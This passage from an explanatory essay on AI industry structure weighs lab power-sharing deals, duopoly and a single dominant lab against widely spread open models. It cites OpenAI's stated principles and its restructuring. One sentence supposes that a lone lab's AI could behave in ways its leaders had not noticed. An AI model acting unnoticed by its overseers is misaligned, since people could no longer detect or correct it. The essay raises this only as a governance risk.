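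Real alliances are less fragile than this, because changing partners takes time and costs money. But the example shows why a bargain that holds between two labs may fail among three. Including the third lab doesn't help unless something stops two of the three from pairing off. A state that feared exclusion could bid for a partner, but it could also subsidise a rival, cut off chips or take over one of the labs.

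### Would a duopoly of power be good for anyone else?

If two labs shared power and kept to the bargain, their race would end, but nobody else would have agreed to the terms. The deal could be positive-sum for the labs and still leave the public worse off. Two labs that controlled most of the world's advanced AI could charge high prices and push for laws that suited them. Firms in the market experiments similarly earned more at their customers' expense when they competed less hard.

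The case for sharing power depends partly on the alternative, a single lab. As in Gan's model, a single lab would have no rival to hurry it. It would also have only one set of weights to protect from theft. But if its leaders abused their power, or its AI behaved in ways they hadn't noticed, nobody else would have an AI capable of exposing or resisting it.

A second lab provides some protection because users can switch to it. When OpenAI took the Pentagon deal, users rallied behind Anthropic and made Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT. Under pressure, OpenAI published details of its contract and answered questions in public. This protection comes from rivalry, so two labs are safer than one only while they stay independent enough to expose each other's failures. A power-sharing deal could weaken the protection, since labs that depended on each other's goodwill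 might be slow to criticise each other or to take each other's customers.

The case for spreading AI widely is that no small group could then dominate everyone else. Open models also let outsiders study and modify AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But in Gan's model more labs make the race more dangerous, and a published model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous. People who fear misuse or accidents more than tyranny will tend to prefer a few labs to many.

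In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI says it prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence. It proposes to achieve this by giving as many people as possible access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman does not offer competing providers as the alternative, so OpenAI could remain at the centre. Access is a weak form of power if the provider can withdraw it. For example, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its unreleased Mythos Preview model to find security flaws, but it still controls the model.

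A few companies could run the most dangerous systems while legislatures, courts and regulators decided what those systems may do. That would keep much of the safety benefit of having few developers without leaving two boards to govern everyone else. OpenAI's restructuring is a modest precedent, because it required an agreement with two attorneys general and a non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the company's shares. A purely private duopoly would have a weaker claim to legitimacy, even if it were stable, because the people living under it could not vote out its leaders or take their business to anyone outside the bargain.
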